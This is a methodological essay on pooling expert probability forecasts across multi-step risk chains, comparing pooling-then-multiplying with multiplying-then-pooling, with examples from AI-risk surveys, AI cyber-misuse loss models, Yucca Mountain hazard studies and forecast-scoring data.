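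The critic who argued this point most strongly imagined two forecasters, Aida, who gives each of six steps a 10% probability, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Multiplying the steps gives one in a million for Aida and about 94% for Bjorn, which average 47%. The critic compared this with 0.4% and argued that 0.4% treats Aida and Bjorn as if each were right about a few steps chosen at random. The critic thought they more likely had different worldviews, so an error by Bjorn on the first step should lower our trust in him on the rest.

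The argument is sound, but the 0.4% comes from changing the pooling rule, because it is the geometric mean of odds of the two original products. Mixing the two people's answers gives 64 combinations, only 2 of which take all six answers from one person. The arithmetic mean of these combinations would be 2.6%, and their geometric mean of odds would be about 0.1%. For this pair, mixing therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of 18 under the arithmetic mean and a factor of four under the geometric mean of odds.

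Froolow replied that he thought 0.4% was the better summary, because averaging to 47% treats Aida's one in a million as if it were roughly 1%. He also knew of no strong theoretical reason to expect particular steps in Carlsmith's argument to be correlated. He posted a table of the correlations between respondents' answers to each pair of steps. It showed more correlation than chance would produce, but he thought most of it involved the step on how hard alignment is. He considered his assumption of independence reasonable, but agreed that if the essay had a critical flaw, this was most likely it. The critic found the table reassuring and softened the objection.

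The table is weak evidence that the correlations between steps were too small to matter. Froolow highlighted only those that were statistically significant at the 5% level, and with 42 respondents a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant. Six steps make 15 pairs, so several correlations of 0.2 could go unnoticed, and their effects could still add up over the six steps. Another reader pointed out that the relevant correlations are between the logarithms of the answers, because the model multiplies the answers together.

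Comparing the simulation with respondents' own products avoids all of this, because it measures the total effect. Froolow also made this comparison and concluded that mixing might lower the result by about half. He thought this was too large to ignore, but not large enough to invalidate the method when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten. In his figures, the reduction is 44% for the arithmetic mean and about 30% for the geometric mean of odds. The reader who had suggested the comparison added that the size of the reduction does not settle which figure to use. In that reader's view, one might want to mix different people's answers if each person's answers are correlated because of shared mistakes in reasoning, but would want to keep each person's answers together if the correlation reflects real connections in the subject.

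The pattern was already partly visible in the essay's summary table, where the experts gave higher answers than the full group on five of the six steps. By far the largest gap was on whether AI would go on to disempower humanity, which Froolow highlighted as the main difference between experts and everyone else. The simulation does not account for this division, so it can combine an expert's answer on one step with a non-expert's on the next.

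Froolow later used the same survey for a second model, which adds timing. The outcome of each run depends on whether an AI catastrophe, a solution to the alignment problem or an unrelated disaster comes first. Adding timing cut the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%, which he offered as evidence that people pay too little attention to the structure of their models. But the 9.8% is almost the same as the product of the steps' arithmetic means. Keeping each respondent's answers together would have raised that figure by more than twice as much as adding timing lowered it.

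### Expert-based models of AI-enabled cyber attacks

More recent simulation models deal with nearer-term harms, especially cyber attacks. They borrow their approach from the security industry, which uses a framework called FAIR. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that FAIR breaks a risk into measurable factors and uses Monte Carlo simulation to express it as an expected loss in money. Researchers have proposed adding Bayesian networks to such frameworks. Neither FAIR nor a Bayesian network determines whether to pool the experts' answers before or after running the model. A team could put the panel's average answer into each table of one network, which would be pool-first, or run the network separately for each expert.

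*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) avoided the choice. Its scenario has six components, from the existence of a criminal group through an email attack on a large American company to the economic damage. The researchers estimated the probability of success for only one of them and did not evaluate the whole scenario, so they had no step probabilities to multiply together.

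Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and built nine complete models. Eight of the 20 authors work at SaferAI, a group that studies how to measure and manage risks from AI, and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), covers the general method. Each model estimates a yearly loss from four factors:

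expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

The probability of success depends on a series of steps, which the team took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The team first estimated each factor for attackers with little or no help from AI, then estimated how the factors would change if the attackers had AI systems with particular scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability.

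For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in two rounds, with a guided discussion of their disagreements between rounds. They gave ranges as well as central estimates. For the other eight models, the team used language models in the role of experts, and one human expert checked all the resulting values for implausible ones.

Murray and colleagues kept each expert's answers together. They fitted a distribution to each estimate, sampled from one expert's distributions for all the factors, repeated this for each expert, and combined the results into a mixture. The mean of this mixture is the average of the experts' own expected losses, so the method is multiply-first with a linear pool. Their outline of the method doesn't specify the weights, but the experts have equal weight if the team drew the same number of samples for each.

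The baseline figures, for attacks without AI, came instead from published data and case studies, and one expert reviewed each model's values. The experts in the two-round study therefore started from a common baseline and disagreed about what AI adds. The spread of the final results does not reflect any disagreement specialists might have about the baseline.

The order of pooling can matter even more in a model of losses than in a chain of probabilities. Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 successful attacks a year costing $1 million each, and another expects 10 costing $100 million each. Both expect losses of $1 billion a year. A mixture also gives $1 billion, but averaging the factors first gives 505 attacks at $50.5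 million each, or about $25.5 billion.

The gap between the two orders depends on how experts disagree, and simulated experts may not disagree in the same way people do. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but they usually expected AI to increase the quantities by less and were more certain of their answers. If they also disagree with one another less than people do, the two orders will give similar results for them, but that would be little evidence that the same holds for a human panel. The team gave the simulated experts different personas, so if one of them gives high answers throughout, the cause may be how its persona was written.

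Keeping each expert's answers together does not help when an expert, like Elena, is undecided between two worldviews. An expert might think companies' defences are equally likely to be good or bad. If they are good, an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding and would do $1 million of damage. If they are bad, it has a 30% chance and would do $3 million. The expected loss per attack is the average of $100,000 and $900,000, or $500,000. But if the expert gives a separate range for each factor and the simulation draws from the two ranges independently, the result is 20% × $2 million, or $400,000. To produce the right figure, the simulation would have to pair this expert's high values, but a form that covers one factor at a time has no place to record that they go together.

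## When pooling by step is justified, and how to repair it

Pool-first is the correct calculation when being right about one step is no evidence of being right about the next. Suppose one panel member has the right answer to the first step and one has the right answer to the second, but the researcher can't tell who they are and has no reason to think they are the same person. Every pairing of a first answer with a second is then equally likely, as pool-first assumes. If the researcher is instead sure that one person is right about every step, the only possible results are the members' own products, and their average is the multiply-first answer.

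Most panels probably fall somewhere between. Let λ be the probability that one person is right on every step, and assume that otherwise a fresh random member is right at each step. With the arithmetic mean,

estimate = λ × multiply-first + (1 − λ) × pool-first.

For Ann and Ben, λ = 50% gives 33%. For the nine reviewers who completed Carlsmith's form, it gives 8.4%, halfway between 5.6% and 11.2%. Nobody knows the right λ for a panel on AI risk, but the formula shows what a defender of pool-first has to argue.

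### Divided expertise

One forecaster may know the technology and another the politics, so that no single forecaster has the best estimate for every step. For example, an engineer may be right about step 1 and a diplomat about step 2, with each guessing 50% on the other step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Diplomat | 50% | 20% | 10% |
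| Correct answers | 80% | 20% | 16% |

Pool-first gives 22.75% and multiply-first gives 25%. Pool-first is closer to the correct 16%, but both are well above it because they give each person's guess as much weight as the other's knowledge. Pool-first is not always closer. If the correct answer to each step were 20% and both people still guessed 50% outside their field, the correct product would be 4%, while multiply-first would give 10% and pool-first 12.25%.

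Divided expertise is mainly an argument for giving different people more weight on different steps. It supports equal weights at each step only if the researcher believes that knowledge is divided but doesn't know who knows about which step. That would be odd, since a person's field is usually easy to find out.

The argument also requires the steps to belong to different fields. In Carlsmith's chain, feasibility and the difficulty of alignment may be separate subjects, as he suspected, but someone who misjudges how society reacts to early accidents will be wrong about both high-impact failures and disempowerment.

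This suggests cutting the chain into blocks. The researcher multiplies each person's answers within a block, averages those products across people, then multiplies the block averages. If steps 1 and 2 form one block and steps 3 to 6 another, the nine reviewers' block averages are 39.7% and 20.3%, and the estimate is 8.0%. Someone else might cut the chain elsewhere and get a different estimate, but they would have to justify the cut with a reason based on the subject matter.

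Dietrich and List give an example of a related method. A group pools its members' probabilities for rain and for heat, then uses an estimate of the correlation between them to set the probability of both. The group could pool that estimate from its members too. Ann and Ben both think their two steps are independent, so for them this method gives 25%. The method keeps the dependence each person sees between the events and ignores the panel covariance, as someone who believes in divided expertise would want.

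### Response style

Some people may simply write down higher numbers than others. Suppose the correct probability for each of two steps is 50%, but half the panel says 70% for both and the other half says 30%. Their products are 49% and 9%, which multiply-first averages to 29%. Pool-first averages each step to 50% and gives the correct product, 25%. With six steps, pool-first still gives the correct product, 1.6%, while multiply-first gives 5.9%.

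This works only if the high and low habits cancel at every step, which isn't guaranteed. If the same panel estimated two steps that each had a correct probability of 60%, the correct product would be 36%, and multiply-first at 29% would be closer than pool-first at 25%. When everyone shares a habit, such as avoiding numbers above 70%, there is no covariance, and both orders are wrong by the same amount.

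The covariance also has to come from the habit, which a researcher can check by including a few unrelated questions with known answers in the survey. A person who tends to give high numbers should give them on any subject. If someone's odds on these questions are too high by a factor of 7/3, dividing that person's odds by 7/3 turns 70% back into 50%. After a matching correction to the low answers, both orders give 25%.

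Another way to do it is to reverse the wording of some questions. A forecaster who says 70% out of habit will say it whether asked if a step will happen or if it will fail, and the second answer implies only a 30% chance that the step happens. If the researcher randomly chooses which steps each person sees reversed, the habit no longer pushes all of that person's answers in one direction, and multiply-first also tends towards 25%. The reversal preserves the effect of a real worldview, since someone who expects institutions to fail will say 70% to one wording and about 30% to the other.

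Carlsmith's reviewers don't seem to be answering purely from habit, because their probabilities for the first two steps have a slightly negative covariance. With nine reviewers this is weak evidence, and habit could still explain some of the covariance later in the chain.

Response style also weakens one of Dietrich and List's reasons for pooling each premise on its own. They argue that if a person's belief about a premise shapes their other beliefs and isn't shaped by them, the other beliefs add no relevant information once we know the belief about the premise. But we can detect a habit of saying 70% only by looking at the person's other answers, so those answers help us interpret their answer about the premise, even though the argument may be right about how the person reasons.

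### Missing answers

Pool-first is convenient when forecasters skip steps, because it can average each step over whoever answered it, while multiply-first needs a complete set of answers from each person. David Wallace left Carlsmith's sixth step blank, but pool-first can still use his other five answers. Adding them to the nine forecasters' answers lowers the result from 5.6% to 5.5%.

Averaging only the answers given is the same as filling each blank with their average. That is reasonable if the people who skip a question would have answered it much as the others did. But in a chain of conditional questions, the people most likely to skip a late step are those who think the earlier steps absurd. If Ben finds step 1 so improbable that he won't answer step 2, pool-first uses Ann's 90% alone and gives 50% × 90% = 45%, which is 20 points higher than the 25% it would have given with his answer.

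Multiply-first also works with missing answers if the researcher accepts a range. Ben skipped step 2 but gave step 1 a probability of 10%, so his product must lie between 0% and 10%. Ann's is 81%, so the mean is between 40.5% and 45.5%. If Ann had skipped step 2 instead, her product could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, and the mean anywhere from 0.5% to 45.5%. Pool-first would give 50% × 10% = 5% in that case, without showing how much the missing answer could change the result.

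The argument for pooling by step is strongest when each panel member covers only their own field, so nobody answers the whole chain. Multiply-first is then impossible because no forecaster has a full set of step probabilities to multiply. But the panel's answers also can't be used to estimate the covariance between steps across forecasters, so the pool-first result can't be checked.

### Reweighting, and weights for each step

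The panel can keep a table of pooled step probabilities and avoid the sure loss that plain averages allow by weighting each forecaster's probability for a step by the product of that forecaster's probabilities for the earlier steps.

1. Give each forecaster a starting weight before looking at any answers.
2. Average the answers to the current step with the current weights, and record the result.
3. Multiply each forecaster's weight by their own answer to that step, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
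4. Move to the next step and repeat.

The recorded averages multiply to the multiply-first estimate, so reweighting repairs the table of steps without changing that estimate. It will not satisfy anyone who rejects the estimate because of response style. It does help when forecasters leave later steps blank. Wallace's answers to the first five steps multiply to 1.7%, which would give him less than 2% of the weight at step 6, so his missing answer there hardly matters.

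A researcher who believes in divided expertise can return to the starting weights wherever the subject changes. Doing this before step 3 gives the 8.0% from the two blocks above.

The researcher can go further by choosing how much weight each person gets on each step, then multiplying the weighted averages. Giving the engineer all the weight on step 1 and the diplomat all the weight on step 2 produces the correct answer, 16%. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* starts from two of the same problems, that judges may have specialised knowledge and that some deserve more trust than others.

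These weights can matter more than the order of pooling. Carla and Dan both put the risk at 9%, but a researcher who sets the weights after reading their answers can produce any result from 1% to 81%. The researcher should base the weights on people's fields or forecasting records, and write them down before reading the answers.

Researchers could also weight forecasters by how coherent their judgments are, an approach from earlier work that *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* extends. A form that asks only for step probabilities doesn't provide enough information to do this, because any set of probabilities is a coherent set of answers to a chain of conditional questions. The researcher also has to ask for something else, most obviously a direct estimate.

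### Asking forecasters to reconcile their answers

A direct estimate is a useful check only if the forecaster doesn't get it by multiplying the step probabilities. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers probably did multiply. A better form would first ask for a direct estimate of the same event that the final step describes, and then ask for the steps. The first answer may anchor the second, so half the panel could get the questions in the opposite order.

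The researcher then shows each person their product beside their direct estimate and asks which one they would change, and why. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 43.5%, but his direct estimate was 65%. He might decide that he had hedged on the difficulty of alignment, that the 65% included routes that skip a premise, or that he was feeling more pessimistic when he gave the direct estimate. Each explanation calls for a different correction, and only he can say which is right. The researcher should keep the original answers along with the revised ones, because people under mild pressure to be consistent may change whichever number is easier to change.

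### The nearest coherent answers

Sometimes the researcher cannot consult the forecasters again. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, note that people who learn that their beliefs are incoherent may want to move to the closest coherent set, and they treat merging experts' forecasts as a similar problem. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi introduced a version of this in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006), in which the researcher takes all the panel's answers together and looks for the single probability distribution closest to them, measured by the sum of the squared differences. They call this the coherent approximation principle, which *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) traces to a "principle of minimal mutilation".

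*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example with missing answers. Three judges each answer two of three questions about events p and q. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the nearest coherent set of probabilities.

| | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Average | Nearest coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
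| p | 75% | 60% | no answer | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| q | 20% | no answer | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| p and q | no answer | 40% | 0% | 20% | 15% |

Each judge is coherent, but the averages make "p and q" twice as likely as q alone, which is impossible. The averages must be adjusted until "p and q" is no more likely than q. Since two people answered each question, the smallest adjustment moves both averages to their midpoint, 15%. If p is step 1 and q is step 2, the pooled probability of step 2 given step 1 is then 15/67.5, or 22%.

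To use the method on a step decomposition, the researcher first converts each person's answers into running products, because the method works on probabilities of events and a conditional probability isn't the probability of an event. Predd and colleagues point out that when everybody has answered every question coherently, the nearest coherent set is the plain average. For running products, this average is the multiply-first answer. The method can therefore extend multiply-first to panels with gaps and contradictions.

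Kokotajlo's answers show that the nearest coherent set depends on which numbers the researcher lists. The running products of his step probabilities are 77%, 69.3%, 52.0%, 46.8%, 44.4% and 43.5%, but he also gave 65% for the last of these events, which contradicts the 43.5%. In a coherent set, the probability can't rise from one step to the next. The nearest such set is 77%, 69.3% and 52.0%, followed by 49.9% three times. That gives a risk of about 50%, but it also makes steps 5 and 6 certain once step 4 has happened, where he had said 95% and 98%. If the researcher enters only the two answers for the final event, the result is 54%.

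The method can also ignore the limits that a person's answers place on the ones they didn't give. Suppose Ann gives 90% for step 1 and 81% for both steps, Ben gives 10% for step 1 and no answer for both, and a third person gives 60% for both and no answer for step 1. The averages are 50% for step 1 and 70.5% for both, and the nearest coherent set puts each at about 60%. But Ben can't coherently give more than 10% for both steps, so the average of all three people's probabilities for both is at most 50.3%. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, considers four proposals for pooling people who have answered different questions and argues that none of them works.

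Forecasts can be corrected for incoherence before or after they are averaged. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* examines when the two orders give different results. Suppose one forecaster says 30% for step 1 and 50% for both steps, which is incoherent, while another says 70% and 10%. Correcting the first forecaster's answers gives 40% for each, and averaging then gives a 25% risk. Averaging first gives 50% for step 1 and 30% for both, which needs no correction, so the risk is 30%. Correcting first seems better when the error is plainly one person's, because averaging with another forecaster's answers can hide it.

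Such slips are common. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students for the probabilities of simple and complex weather events. None of the students gave a coherent set of probabilities, but the researchers found coherent sets close to their answers.

### How engineers pool expert models

Ten earth scientists faced a version of this problem at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a radioactive waste repository. The US Department of Energy wanted the probability that a volcanic event would disrupt the site. According to *The Yucca Mountain probabilistic volcanic hazard analysis project*, the study's analysts ran each expert's model separately and then pooled the outputs.

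*Results of the probabilistic volcanic hazard analysis project* explains that each scientist chose one or more approaches and put numbers on their own uncertainty. The analysts drew each expert's choices as a logic tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible model or value with a conditional probability. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* describes how multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the expert's confidence in that combination of choices, and how each combination implies a yearly frequency of volcanic events cutting through the repository. Wendell Duffield's tree gave an average of 1.6 in a billion a year, and George Thompson's gave 33 in a billion, about 20 times as much.

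The analysts could hardly have averaged the inputs, because an average dike length combined with an average event rate would not have matched any expert's map. A dike is a sheet of magma that cuts through rock, and one input was its maximum length. This mattered a lot in George Walker's model, because a long dike could reach the site from Crater Flat, a volcanic area nearby. It mattered little in Mel Kuntz's model, because most of the danger came from events close to the site. Bruce Crowe's map of volcanic zones depended on which geological period he was using.

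AI risk arguments with six named premises look more uniform than this, but even Carlsmith's reviewers didn't all distinguish disempowerment from catastrophe in the same way.

*Probabilistic seismic hazard analyses for ground motions and fault displacement* (Stepp, Wong and colleagues, 2001) describes a study of earthquakes at the same site that divided the work by speciality. Six teams of three experts assessed the sources of earthquakes and the movement of faults, and seven individual experts assessed how strongly the ground would shake. An estimate of shaking needs both, so it has to join one group's answers to the other's. The experts also attended workshops where they shared data and agreed on which parameters and issues to evaluate. The split by speciality resembles the division into blocks, with the break between two kinds of expertise.

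Pooling inputs is common in other fields. Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen (2018), in *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions*, call it the most common way to combine expert opinions in Bayesian networks, and compare it with pooling outputs. Their network has 49 linked variables that affect whether people can find their way around an airport, and 99 survey respondents supplied probabilities. Averaging the respondents' probabilities in every table and running one network gave an 80.6% chance of effective wayfinding. Running a separate network for each respondent and averaging the results gave 75.2%. For human factors, such as spatial skill and anxiety, the figures were 80.3% and 70.8%.

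Farr and colleagues mention speed as an advantage of pooling inputs. With one network, an analyst can change an assumption and see the effect at once, while pooling outputs requires changing 99 networks and averaging again. A spreadsheet can do either instantly for six steps and a dozen people, so this advantage doesn't carry over to AI risk panels. Farr and colleagues also note that pooling outputs preserves each respondent's model and shows how far the results spread.

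Their breakdown by sex shows how easily the two orders can measure different things. In the single network, built from everyone's answers, setting the traveller's sex to female gave a lower probability of good human factors (77.9%) than setting it to male (83.7%). With separate networks, the average across female respondents' models was higher (74.0%) than the average across male respondents' models (68.1%). The second comparison is therefore between groups of survey respondents rather than groups of travellers.

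### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

The airport study recorded no outcomes, so it can't show which order was more accurate. Predd and colleagues scored forecasts against outcomes, using five older collections of answers from MBA students, basketball fans and homeowners in Houston. Each person gave probabilities for 34 events, 10 simple and 24 combinations such as "p and q" or "p or not q". The scores below are average Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better.

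| Subject | People | Original answers | Each person made coherent | Averaged event by event | Panel fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

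Fitting the panel's answers together with a fast approximation to the coherent approximation principle beat event-by-event averaging on all five subjects. But on a second measure, the gap between the average forecast for events that happened and for events that didn't, the fitted panel did worse than individually corrected answers on four of the five.

Some of the improvement in Brier scores was bound to happen. Every possible outcome is a coherent set of zeros and ones, and moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set brings it closer to every coherent set, including the outcome that occurs. In the three-judge example, moving q from 10% to 15% and "p and q" from 20% to 15% improves the total score in every possible case. But only the total is guaranteed to improve. If p and q both happen, the score for "p and q", the event people care about in a risk estimate, gets worse.

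These data don't compare pool-first with multiply-first, because the judges gave probabilities for conjunctions directly and nobody multiplied conditional probabilities averaged across people. The guarantee about total scores doesn't show which order is better either, because both can produce coherent probabilities.

Neither order has a track record on AI catastrophe, and neither can have one soon, because the questions run to 2070 or 2100. A test would need chains that resolve sooner, such as whether a company will release a certain model by June, whether the model will then pass a certain evaluation, and whether a regulator will then act. Forecasters would give a probability for each step and a direct estimate for the whole chain, and the researcher would score both orders on whether the whole chain came true.

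Testing which order is more accurate would take many chains. If pool-first gives a probability of a, multiply-first gives b, and b is the true probability, the difference in average Brier score reaches two standard errors after about 16 × b × (1 − b) / (b − a)² independent chains. That is about 150 chains for Ann and Ben's 25% and 41%, and about 500 for the nine reviewers' 5.6% and 11.2%. Even then, the result would apply only to panels whose members disagree for reasons similar to those in the panels tested. One order might be more accurate for a panel of engineers and diplomats, and the other for a panel split by worldview.

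### What a panel should publish

If the panel publishes one row for each forecaster, with every step answer, the direct estimate, and any blanks left blank, readers can pool and multiply in either order, under any pooling rule. The rows can be anonymous, as long as each forecaster's answers stay together. Good Judgment published only medians for its final round, so readers can't calculate the multiply-first answer for that round.

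If even anonymous rows would identify people, the panel can publish two averages for each step, one of the forecasters' answers and one of their running products. For six steps that makes eleven numbers, since the two averages are the same at step 1. If the same people answered every step, these numbers are enough to calculate the equally weighted arithmetic mean in both orders, pooling before multiplying and multiplying before pooling. The covariances between pairs of steps are not an adequate substitute, because they can miss a difference between the two results when there are more than two steps. For the median or the geometric mean of odds, the panel would have to calculate both orders itself and publish the results.

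The exact wording of the questions also matters, including whether the direct estimate covers only the listed steps or any route to the outcome. It also matters whether forecasters gave that estimate before or after seeing the product of their step probabilities, what weights the researcher used and when they were fixed, and how the researcher treated answers of 0% and 100%. Each forecaster's field and a sentence or two of reasons for each step would help readers judge whether a high answer on two steps comes from one belief about the world, separate knowledge, or a habit of giving high numbers.
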